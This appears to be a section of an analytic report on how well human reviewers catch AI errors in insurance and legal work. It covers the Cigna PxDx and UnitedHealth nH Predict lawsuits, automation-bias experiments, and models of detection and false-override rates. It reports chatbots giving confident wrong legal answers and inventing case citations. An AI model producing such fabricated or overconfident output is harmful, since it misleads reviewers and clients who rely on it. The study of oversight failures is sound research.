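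These percentages measure only disagreement, so two underwriters who agree could both be wrong. But if they ask $9,500 and $16,700 for the same risk, at least one of them is far from the correct price. The result comes from one unnamed company, and staff at other insurers may not differ as much. Still, it weakens the assurance that "the underwriter would have noticed", because that depends on which underwriter opened the file.

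It also affects how to judge overrides. The baker's underwriter raised the premium from $9,000 to $12,000, a difference of 29% on the same measure. That is much smaller than the usual gap between two colleagues at the company in the book. If the auditor would have left the premium at $9,000, his disagreement is poor evidence of a false override. For better evidence, he would need the views of several underwriters who had not seen the system's suggestion, and even their average might be wrong about electric bikes.

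An insurer could take the audit as a reason to trust the system more. A scoring model of the usual kind gives the same file the same score every time, so replacing 50 underwriters with one model removes their disagreement. But if the model makes an error, it repeats that error on every similar bakery, while the underwriters' errors are scattered. Scattered errors also do harm. Kahneman and his co-authors point out that an insurer loses business when it quotes too high and loses money when it quotes too low, so the errors do not cancel out. With many underwriters, though, one of them might know about battery fires and tell the others.

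### Cigna's PxDx

A reviewer can't use her knowledge if she never opens the file. The best-documented disputes over whether reviewers do so come from American health insurance, where assessing a claim includes deciding whether a treatment was medically necessary. The reviewer is a doctor employed by the insurer, called a medical director. Many states require such a review before an insurer can deny a claim on medical grounds.

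*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) is a ProPublica and Capitol Forum investigation of a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It drew on internal documents and interviews with former staff. According to the documents, Cigna's doctors used the system to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month. Even if she had done nothing else for 160 working hours, she would have had less than ten seconds for each.

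One of her denials concerned a $350 blood test. The patient had bone pain, his doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D, and the test confirmed it. In its letter, Cigna said the test was not medically necessary. Former employees told Rucker and colleagues that medical directors did not see patient records, so the doctor who signed the letter could not learn why the patient's own doctor had ordered the test.

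The figure of 1.2 seconds is probably an average over claims denied in batches, not the time a doctor spent looking at each one. Patients who later sued Cigna in California allege that the system lets doctors deny hundreds or thousands of claims at once when treatments fail to match preset criteria. A doctor who signs off on a batch of denials with one click spends very little time per claim, even if she thinks for a while before clicking.

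Cigna disputes much of this description. In a statement reported in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), the company said that PxDx reviews take place only after treatment, so no patient goes without care because of them, and that most patients pay nothing extra even if Cigna denies the claim. It called PxDx a simple, industry-standard process for common, relatively cheap tests and treatments, and said it was "not powered by AI or an algorithm". Cigna said in an earlier statement, reported in Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx. In its formal answer to the court, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

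Whether PxDx counts as AI matters little for the reviewer's role, since a doctor who doesn't open the file will miss an error from any source. Cigna has a better argument if the criteria really are mechanical. If a plan never pays for a certain test with a certain diagnosis, a doctor adds nothing by studying each claim and would do better to check the criteria. This argument is weaker for the vitamin D test, because the reason for the test lay in the patient's symptoms, which a billing code may not capture.

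The court has ruled on one part of the dispute. Cigna argued that because doctors operate PxDx, it had kept the promise in its plans that a medical director would decide on medical necessity. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected this argument. The judge wrote that the plan's wording does not allow Cigna to leave the decision to an algorithm and have a doctor just push the button. He added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

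The word "allegedly" is important because a judge at that stage has to assume that the plaintiffs' account is true, and he has not found that Cigna's doctors worked as the plaintiffs describe. He did look at evidence on one factual point, and Cigna won. Three of the six plaintiffs had said that PxDx denied their claims. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that none existed for these three. The three offered nothing to contradict her, and the judge dismissed the parts of their case that depended on PxDx. Patients evidently find it hard to tell what sort of review they received.

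The case was still going in late 2026. Two named plaintiffs remained by August, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reported that on 30 October the plaintiffs asked the court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

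### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the parent of a large American health insurer, concerns nH Predict, a tool built by its subsidiary naviHealth to predict how many days of care a patient should need. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in a newsletter critical of the industry, explains that the tool makes its estimate by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

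The complaint, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny care in breach of its insurance agreements. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed and that they won about 90% of their appeals. These figures do not support the "90% error rate" that people now quote for the AI system, which the lawsuit bases on the share of appeals won. With 10,000 denials, there would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and the other 9,980 denials could all be right or all be wrong. HEALTH CARE un-covered also reports that plans reversed 97% of the appealed nursing-facility denials that naviHealth had processed, but that figure too covers only appealed denials.

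Another allegation is more relevant to human checking. According to the newsletter, internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average across many patients, an employee could extend one stay but would have to shorten another to compensate. An employee with enough time to read the file and enough experience to see that the projection was wrong could still have good reason to follow it.

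UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions, and it has objected to some of the plaintiffs' requests for evidence because they assume that it does, which it calls a "faulty premise". No court has yet settled whether the denial is true. The district judge dismissed several state-law claims because federal law overrides them. He let two contract claims continue because the insurance documents promised decisions by "clinical services staff" and "physicians". UnitedHealth then asked the court to decide first whether the company had used nH Predict in place of doctors in the named patients' cases, but the court refused to split the case that way.

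The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth must also hand over performance evaluations and pay records for the staff, including medical directors, who recommend how much care patients get, but it can withhold the source code. The pay records may well be more useful than the source code for learning how much freedom the reviewers had. The order explicitly leaves the question of coverage decisions for later.

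The same order cites a US Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The court mentioned this to explain why older documents are relevant. It made no finding about the cause, and a new contractor with stricter policies could have raised the denial rate even without an algorithm.

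In May the US District Court for the District of Minnesota reset the deadlines for gathering evidence and requesting class-action status (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). By August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a "filed-rate" defence, which generally stops customers from suing over prices that an insurer has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs object that the company could have raised it months earlier (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

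Neither case contains evidence that the reviewers lacked skill, even if everything the plaintiffs allege is true. On the plaintiffs' account, Cigna's doctors failed because nobody expected them to open the file, and naviHealth's staff failed because they could get into trouble for disagreeing with the projection, so more training would not have helped either group.

### The missing experiments

Almost no published controlled studies have tested underwriters or claims adjusters using algorithmic advice. Such a study would give insurance professionals realistic files, some with correct AI output and some with planted errors, and compare them with colleagues who worked without the system. Researchers could then measure how often the professionals caught the errors and how often they overrode correct output. Without such studies, nobody can say whether a typical underwriter catches three in ten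 or nine in ten of the surveys that AI misreads. The surveys of insurers count how many companies use AI, and the audit in *Noise* tested people without it.

These experiments are harder than the ones in law because there is no "right answer", but they are still possible. A researcher who changes "storeroom only" to "yes" in the baker's file knows that the entry is wrong, even though the correct premium is a matter of opinion. Closed claims are better still because the repair costs are known. The researcher can show an adjuster the original photographs with an AI estimate, then compare the adjuster's figure with what the repairs cost. The experiments couldn't identify wrong refusals, because neither the insurer nor the researcher knows what happened to the applicants the insurer turned away.

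Some insurers may have run such tests privately, but they have a reason to keep quiet about poor results. An insurer that measures how often its reviewers miss errors creates a document that a future plaintiff could demand to see. The Minnesota order, for example, also covers the records of UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board on its oversight of nH Predict.

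## Why trained reviewers accept wrong AI output

A claims handler who can recognize a bent frame can still approve an AI estimate that leaves out the damage. The explanations for this come mainly from aviation, medicine, visual search experiments and, more recently, law schools, rather than from insurance. They concern where reviewers direct their attention, how often they encounter errors, what they read first, how the text sounds and how hard it is to object.

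### Attention goes where it seems to be needed

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), the classic review of earlier experiments, found that complacency appears when people have to watch a machine while also doing other tasks by hand. Suppose a claims handler has forty AI estimates to approve, two customers on hold and a fraud report due at five. She answers the phone instead of checking the estimates, because the customers will hang up if she ignores them, while nothing happens if she skips checking an estimate that was right anyway.

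A reviewer who accepts estimates without properly checking them is rationing her time more than being lazy, and this may be sensible. If 99 estimates in 100 are correct and a proper check takes ten minutes, she has to work for more than 16 hours, on average, to find one bad estimate. But she decides how much to check based on how reliable the system seems, and that impression rests partly on estimates she never checked. If she accepts an estimate unchecked and hears no more about it, it feels correct to her.

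Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. They also argued that automation bias, which researchers had usually studied separately, depends on similar processes of attention. On that view, a claims handler who sees a crooked bonnet and approves the estimate anyway may have looked at the bonnet without taking it in, and so never weighed it against the system's advice.

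*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, links automation bias and complacency to different kinds of machine error. Incorrect advice triggers automation bias, while missing advice reveals complacency, since only a reviewer who is still watching for herself will notice that the advice never came. A law firm partner may accept a draft opinion that misstates a recent appeal ruling because of automation bias, and one that omits the ruling because of complacency.

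### People stop looking for what they rarely find

People miss rare things even when there is no machine to trust. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in pictures of overlapping objects, much as a baggage screener looks for a knife in an X-ray. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People give up on each picture sooner when they seldom find anything.

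If reviewers behave the same way, a more accurate AI system makes fewer errors, but its reviewer catches a smaller share of them. Reading a legal opinion is very different from glancing at pictures, though, and the effect probably depends on the kind of check. A lawyer who looks up every citation follows a fixed procedure with a clear end. She may be tempted to skip it when errors are rare, but once she has searched for a nonexistent case, its absence is no harder to notice. When she looks for a relevant ruling that the draft omitted, she has to decide when to stop, as Wolfe's volunteers did, and she will probably stop earlier after fifty drafts with nothing missing.

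### The answer that comes first

People who see a number before making their own estimate tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. The AI system valued the damage in the baker's kitchen at $40,000. A handler who starts from that figure might only add $3,000 for the ovens, but might have reached $60,000 by starting from the photographs. A conclusion can have a similar effect. A partner who has just read that the manufacturer is allowed to leave the contract checks whether the clauses support that, and may not ask what else they could mean.

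Anchoring can also make reviewers look better than they are. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people who corrected a machine's labels on text made more systematic errors than people who labelled it from scratch. Two reviewers who saw the same suggestion may therefore agree because both accepted the same mistake. An insurer that saw its underwriters' premiums converge after it introduced a scoring system could easily take this for an improvement.

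A randomised trial with physicians in Pakistan directly tested the effect of wrong advice from a language model. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for the trial, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using the usual reference sources and, if they chose, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

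Other physicians scored the reasoning without knowing which group they were marking. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and the group whose advice contained planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. These averages cover all six cases, including three where both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the faulty cases was about 28 points.

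The trial had no group without AI, so its scores don't show how much of the gap was due to automation bias. Some of the physicians who followed a wrong recommendation would have reached the right diagnosis alone, and that is automation bias. Others would have been wrong anyway and only missed the help that the other group received.

A later trial suggests that the problem was at least partly that physicians did not use knowledge they already had. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians judged six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, again with three planted errors. The half who also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The rating showed them where to be careful but did not give the diagnosis, so they had to find the right answer themselves.

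### Prose that gives no warning

The weak parts of a trainee's memo are often visible because the sentences get vague, or the trainee writes "I think" and leaves a gap in the footnotes. A partner learns to slow down there. A language model can write a paragraph based on a guess as fluently as one based on three binding decisions. When it does, the partner loses a cue she used to decide what to check closely.

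Asking an AI system how sure it is may not help a reviewer spot its wrong answers. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, gave three consumer chatbots 60 problems in Indian contract law and asked for a verdict with a confidence score from 1 to 10. Meta AI gave 19 wrong answers with a score of 9 or more, Perplexity gave 9, and ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, gave only 4. Accuracy was lowest on problems about recent law, including a 2018 reform that changed when a court will order someone to perform a contract. The researchers told each chatbot to act as a senior jurist and give a definite verdict, which probably raised the scores. Still, a reviewer who trusted every answer with a score of 9 or more would have accepted many more errors from Meta AI than from ChatGPT, and the scores alone would not have revealed the difference.

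Explanations also have a mixed record. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) cites several experiments in which a free-form explanation made people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. A fluent explanation can itself be persuasive. In the research the paper cites, explanations that pointed to evidence the reader could look up did better.

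Being fooled may teach people to check. John and colleagues also surveyed 380 Indian law students, and those who had come across made-up citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, against 2.8 for those who had never come across one. But the cause could run the other way, because students who check more citations will find more fakes. Some of the students who reported no fakes may have received several and not noticed.

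### Objecting takes more effort than agreeing

The baker's underwriter can accept the suggested premium with one click, but to change it she may have to enter a new figure, choose a reason from a menu and defend the decision to a manager. The naviHealth staff described in the lawsuit against UnitedHealth allegedly risked discipline for departing from the algorithm's projections. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that psychological research traces automation bias to a person's motivation and organisation as well as to the system's design, so an employer can cause it even with a well-designed tool.

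Beck and colleagues measured a small version of this cost in an experiment with 2,784 people hired online for paid tasks. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and had to mark a claim above each table, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", as correct or incorrect. The researchers wrote the claims themselves, which let them choose where to put the errors. Half the participants could reject a claim with a click, while the rest also had to type the right number.

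Participants who had to supply the number rejected fewer claims and let more wrong ones through, as the researchers had predicted. But they also made fewer false overrides. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the group that only had to click, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors. The extra work seems to have discouraged careless objections as well as good ones. Typing a number is only a mild deterrent, however, and having to write a memo to a manager could well deter people who are sure they are right.

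The experiment also tested whether first impressions matter by making the first three claims all true for half the participants and all false for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to how people handled the remaining seven. Long experience of a reliable system may make people complacent, but three true claims were not enough to do so. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants did not improve accuracy either, but it was only 75 pence, so this is weak evidence about the effect of larger payments.

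Attitudes to AI mattered more. About 1,200 of the participants had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, and those who liked AI accepted more of the false claims. Sceptics were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more true claims. This is weak evidence that insurers should hire sceptics, because four of the seven claims that counted were false, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 57%. With a system that is right nineteen times in twenty, the sceptics' habit of rejecting true claims would reduce their accuracy much more.

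The kind of error had the largest effect on whether participants caught it. They caught 82% of the wrong digits and about 77% of the numbers copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the accounting rules, even though a summary of the rules was on the screen. Also, 79% of participants rejected a true claim that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know two ways of counting emissions from electricity. Those failures seem to come more from a lack of knowledge than from deferring to the AI. Everyone did the task with suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of the missed errors people would have avoided on their own.

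### Sixty-six law students and a pile of debt cases

In a legal study that included an unaided group for comparison, AI advice made reviewers better. The study looked at default judgments, which a court can grant when the person sued never responds. In Los Angeles only 6% of people sued over a debt respond, so court staff have to find the flaws that a defendant's lawyer would otherwise point out. The staff receive as many as 30,000 requests a year, and their lawyers spend about four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen legal requirements, such as that the company suing owns the debt and has not sued too late.

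Worledge and colleagues first audited how well this worked without AI. Three law students independently used written guidelines to check 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to a company that buys unpaid debts. In 4% of the cases they found a defect that should have prevented judgment, such as an expired time limit. In 10% the amount should have been lower, and in 32% the company should have had to correct its papers first. These percentages are approximate because the students sometimes disagreed and the researchers used the majority view. Like the government lawyers who missed provisions of state law, the court's staff made these errors without AI advice.

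The team then built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each requirement, it retrieves the relevant pages, picks out quotations or tables, and confirms that they appear in the file. It writes a recommendation of "satisfied" or "not satisfied" only after this check, with links that open the original page at the quoted passage.

To test the assistant, the researchers gave 66 other law students 80 minutes of training and randomly assigned them to work with or without it. Each student reviewed 12 cases against the same checklist of seven requirements, with up to ten minutes per case. Average accuracy across the requirements was about 94% with the assistant and 88% without it, a difference of 5.3 percentage points before rounding, so the aided students made roughly half as many mistakes. They also took 25.9% less time.

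The direction of those mistakes matters because the main worry about automation bias is that reviewers will miss errors. The following counts are calculated from the study's published rates, with 204 reviews in each group, and cover the five requirements that at least one case failed to meet.

| Requirement | Real defects | Defects missed, unaided | Defects missed, aided | Wrong rejections, unaided | Wrong rejections, aided |
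|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 32 | 3 | 1 | 42 | 23 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 6 | 7 | 25 | 9 |
| Amount matches the complaint | 18 | 7 | 1 | 13 | 18 |
| Balance of the debt | 14 | 3 | 2 | 26 | 9 |
| Chain of ownership | 6 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 11 |

Most of the improvement came from students reporting fewer defects that weren't there. Wrong rejections fell from 128 to 70, while missed defects fell from 22 to 14. This is probably because a student who cannot find the date of last payment in 55 pages concludes that it is missing, and the assistant shows her where it is. The drop in missed defects came almost entirely from one requirement, comparing the amount requested with the amount in the complaint. The assistant did not help students catch more defects in the debtor's address or the chain of ownership.

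Worledge and colleagues looked for over-reliance separately. They counted the cases in which an aided student accepted a wrong recommendation from the assistant although an unaided student had judged the same requirement correctly. This measures automation bias better than the physicians' trial could, because it shows how someone did without the advice. Aided students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students avoided. There were only a few of these for each requirement, but they occurred across several requirements. The assistant's accuracy figures imply that roughly 100 of about 1,400 recommendations were wrong, so the study provides little data on how people behave when the assistant fails.

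### Why the students did better than the physicians

The two results are less contradictory than they look, because the physicians in the error group received bad advice in half their cases and the students in about one recommendation in fourteen. The students' assistant was also more accurate than unaided students on every requirement, so they were usually right to follow it. Both groups accepted some wrong advice, but the students gained more from the good advice than they lost from the bad.

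The quotations probably helped as well. Finding a payment date in a long file is slow, but reading a highlighted sentence takes seconds, so the assistant made it quicker to disagree with it as well as to agree. An earlier experiment with 206 law students, which Worledge and colleagues cite, fits this explanation. AI highlighting of passages in legal complaints cut the students' time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone saved no time and improved nothing. But nobody in the Los Angeles study used a version without quotations, so how much of the benefit came from them is unknown.

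The questions were also unusually narrow. Each had a yes-or-no answer, and the file contained everything needed to answer it. A student who doubted the assistant could find the answer by reading the file. The partner can't answer the manufacturer's question by reading the draft and the client's papers, because neither includes the missing appeal ruling.

The students had ten minutes for each case, while the court's lawyers take about four. With four minutes, unaided reviewers would finish less of the checklist, which could make the assistant look even better, but aided reviewers might also stop opening the quotations. The study doesn't show which effect would be larger. The students also had little else to do, so the test lacked the competing tasks that produce complacency in Parasuraman and Manzey's account. Another limitation is that the people who built the assistant ran the test, although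 they say a few hours with law students is only a proof of concept.

Judges who use crime-risk scores are a second legal exception to the rule that people defer to machines. American courts use these scores, typically produced by fairly simple statistical formulas, when deciding whom to release before trial and how to sentence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research in *Man and Machine* and concluded that the scores have had at most modest effects on these decisions. Judges often override them. A judge sees things the formula leaves out, such as remorse, and weighs aims the score does not measure, such as deterrence. There is little evidence on when these overrides improve decisions, so the judges' independence does not show that they rely on the scores appropriately, and some may be ignoring good advice.

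### How much expertise helps

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) compared how radiologists with different levels of experience responded to wrong AI suggestions. In the experiment, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, and 12 of the suggestions were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, every group classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right about 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%. Even the most experienced group was therefore wrong more than half the time. However, that group had only five radiologists, and nobody in the study read the images without suggestions.

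Other research supports the same conclusion but differs on how strong the protection is. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task or knowledge of it. All four that found no bias used experts on work that matched their jobs, and three more studies with such experts found only weak bias. The survey's categories add up to ten studies rather than nine, so its counts are approximate, but the pattern is clear enough. Its explanation is that online workers have little reason to review advice properly, but they also lack the knowledge to do so, and comparing studies after the fact cannot separate the two causes.

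Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts too and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. The physicians' errors after 20 hours of AI training fit that conclusion, but the study had no untrained group for comparison, so how much the training helped is unknown.

This evidence suggests that expertise reduces automation bias without removing it. An expert has more evidence to weigh against the system's answer, because she knows what the accounting rule means or how a bent frame changes the line of a bonnet. This knowledge does little against complacency, because it helps only if she is checking the output attentively. Senior people in an office also tend to have the most work competing for their attention. A partner may be the only person in the firm who would notice that the appeal ruling is missing, and also the person with the least time to think about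 the draft.

Expertise might also only delay the bias, if experts start out vigilant and relax after a year of good output. These experiments were too short to test that, since the annotators saw ten tables, the physicians worked for 75 minutes and the law students took part for four hours. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the Los Angeles court, whose staff often have months of experience with these cases. It could show whether experienced reviewers still open the quotations after several hundred files.

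## What checking costs, and when it improves the result

The gains in the debt-case study came from an assistant built for that one task, so a firm with an ordinary research tool can't assume it will see the same gains. It has to find out whether drafting with AI and checking the draft takes less time than doing the work by hand, and whether the checking improves the result.

### Where the hours go

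Suppose, for illustration, that the manufacturer's opinion takes a lawyer six hours without AI. With an AI tool, the draft takes half an hour, checking the authorities it cites takes three hours, and searching for ones it omitted takes another hour and a half. The total is five hours, so the tool saves one hour. If the lawyer skips the search for omissions, the tool saves two and a half hours.

Checking the cases in an AI draft takes three hours because the lawyer has to open each one for the first time and work out why it is there. When she writes without AI, she reads the cases while deciding what to write, so her six hours already include much of the checking.

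The search for omissions is the easiest step to drop. It usually finds nothing and leaves no trace in the opinion, so the client can't tell five hours of work from three and a half. If the client pays a fixed fee, the firm keeps the time it saves by skipping the search, and a rival that never searches can quote a lower fee. Hourly billing weakens the incentive to skip it, but a client may object to paying for a ninety-minute search that found nothing.

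The search can still save the client money. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 2% chance that the draft omits an important ruling, the search would find it 70% of the time, and missing it would cost the manufacturer $200,000. The search then prevents an average loss of $2,800 and costs $600 at $400 an hour. Yet a lawyer who always skipped it would do harm in only about one opinion in 70, so the search would keep seeming like a waste of time to her. Clients may not notice its value either. Williams cites a 2026 survey in which 83% of in-house legal leaders could not measure whether their AI spending was working.

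### The verification-value paradox

In the example, checking uses up most of the time that drafting saves. *The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) argues that this is the usual result in legal practice. Yuvaraj writes that AI products have no connection to reality and are not transparent, while lawyers owe duties of honesty and must not mislead the court. He argues that lawyers must therefore do more manual verification in proportion to any gain in efficiency, so the net value is often negligible. The legal news site Above the Law quotes his conclusion that people have "grossly overestimated" AI's value to lawyers because they underestimate the cost of verification. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (University of Auckland, 2025), Yuvaraj calls the paradox a hypothesis.

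Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner's critique, objects that lawyers already verify everything, including juniors' memos, and that editing a decent draft is faster than writing from scratch. It adds that Yuvaraj has no measurements of time and gives only a paragraph to lawyers who never go to court. A commenter replied that looking for a made-up case can take a long time because you never find it, and that lawyers also have to check for what the AI left out.

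If a partner reviews every memo, including those written by juniors, only the extra time it takes to review an AI draft counts against the tool. But a junior who wrote a memo has read the cases and can explain why she left one out. A partner reviewing an AI draft may have to read the cases herself or pay a junior to do it.

A better objection is that many tasks are much quicker to check than to do. Finding a mathematical proof can take years, but once someone has written it in a formal language, a program can check every step. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for law, in which a language model makes claims and a separate program accepts only those it can verify. The paper concedes that legal questions often have competing interpretations, which most mathematical statements do not. Still, some everyday legal checks are quick. A lawyer can compare a drafted clause with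 the agreed terms, or confirm a payment date from a highlighted quotation, in far less time than it takes to draft the clause or find the date.

By contrast, checking for a missing ruling means repeating the search. The paradox is therefore most convincing for legal research that has to be complete, and least convincing for drafting from a known set of facts. Yuvaraj qualifies his claim with "often", which allows for both cases, but he has no measurements to show how often it holds.

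### What the law-student trials measured

Comparing how long people take with and without AI can show whether checking always uses up the time saved. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, made this comparison with 60 students at the University of Minnesota in the summer of 2023. After several hours of training, the students completed four tasks of the kind junior lawyers do, with access to GPT-4 assigned at random. The researchers graded the work without knowing who had used it.

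| Task | Change in time with GPT-4 | Change in grade, on a 4-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint starting a lawsuit | −24.1% | +0.17 |
| Contract | −32.1% | +0.24 |
| Section of an employee handbook | −21.1% | +0.07 |
| Client memo | −11.8% | −0.07 |

Students saved time on every task, and their grades barely changed. The client memo, the closest of the four tasks to the manufacturer's opinion, had the smallest time saving and the only fall in grade. That fits the idea that AI helps least where the work is mainly legal analysis, although one memo can't establish it. Where GPT-4 improved quality, the weakest students gained most.

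*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, with more advanced law students, six tasks and two newer tools. The tools were Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources before answering, and o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering. Both significantly improved the quality of the work. Productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks. If productivity means output per hour, the time savings in the GPT-4 trial correspond to gains of only 13% to 47%, ignoring the small changes in grades.

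According to an earlier version of *AI-Powered Lawyering*, students using o1-preview produced some hallucinations, while those using Vincent AI produced about as many as students without AI. So at least one tool made students more productive without adding hallucinations. Schwarcz and colleagues disclose that OpenAI and the owner of Vincent AI gave participants free access to their products but no money. Two law firms and two law schools paid for the study.

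These trials count against a strong form of the paradox, in which AI saves no time. They are weaker evidence of how much time a firm would save. The students' times include only the checking they chose to do, and they didn't risk a client's lawsuit or a judge's fine for a mistake, so a practising lawyer might check for longer. The tools are at least two generations out of date, and better ones may save more time. A grade for the whole document also doesn't show what share of the AI's errors the student caught.

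### How a more accurate tool can let more errors through

An error reaches the client only if the tool makes it and the reviewer misses it:

share of outputs with an error that slips through = error rate × (1 − detection rate)

In another illustrative example, a firm's AI tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 10% are wrong. The reviewer catches 80% of the errors, so 20 wrong outputs get through. The firm then buys a better tool that is wrong only 4% of the time. Because the reviewer now seldom finds an error, they check less carefully and catch only 40%, so 24 of the 40 wrong outputs get through. The firm's clients receive more errors than before, even though the new tool makes fewer than half as many. To keep the number at 20, the reviewer would have to catch half of the new tool's errors.

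A reviewer's detection rate can fall even when she checks as carefully as before. Suppose that 80 of the old tool's 100 errors were invented cases, all of which she caught, and 20 were misread cases, all of which she missed. The new tool looks up its citations, so it invents only 20 cases, but it still misreads 20. She still misses 20 errors, but her detection rate has dropped from 80% to 50%. Only the further drop from 50% to 40% comes from worse checking. A firm that tracks a single detection rate for all errors couldn't tell these causes apart.

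The number of things to check matters too. *Who Checks the Citations?* compared ChatGPT models and found that 6.57% of GPT-5.1's citations were to nonexistent or misnamed cases, against 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release. At the higher rate, a document with 20 citations would contain an average of 1.3 such errors.

The newer models also put more citations in each document and cited less famous cases, which are harder to verify. If cheaper drafting leads people to file more documents, as the paper predicts, the amount of checking could grow even if the error rate fell.

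### When review makes the result worse

Reviewers also make false overrides, changing correct outputs into wrong ones. If every error matters equally, review improves the result only when

error rate × detection rate > (1 − error rate) × false-override rate

Suppose that 4% of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and that the reviewer corrects half of those but spoils 3% of the correct ones. She corrects 20 outputs and spoils about 29, so the number of wrong outputs rises from 40 to 49. A false-override rate of only 3% adds more errors than she removes because there are 24 times as many correct outputs as wrong ones.

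With the older tool, which was wrong 10% of the time, the same reviewer would correct 50 outputs and spoil 27. Even with her skill unchanged, she would spoil more outputs than she corrects once the tool's error rate fell below about 5.7%.

The conclusion can change if a missed error costs more than a false override. Suppose a missed error in legal work costs the client $50,000, while a false override costs $2,000 because the lawyer removes a sound citation and has to find another. Correcting 20 errors then saves $1 million, and spoiling 29 outputs costs about $58,000. If we leave out the reviewer's pay, review is worthwhile whenever a missed error costs more than 1.44 times as much as a false override.

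In claims assessment, by contrast, a handler's wrong overrides can involve more money than the errors she corrects. Suppose the system typically errs by overpaying $500, and the handler's false overrides typically refuse valid claims worth $20,000. She prevents $10,000 in overpayments and wrongly refuses about $576,000 in claims. Unless customers appealed, the insurer's accounts would record both amounts as savings, and the insurer could easily conclude that she was doing excellent work.

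### People, AI systems and the two together

To learn whether review helps in practice, researchers have to measure how the AI system performs alone, as well as how the person performs with and without it. The two law-student trials only compared students with and without AI, so they can't show whether the students improved on what the AI would have produced by itself.

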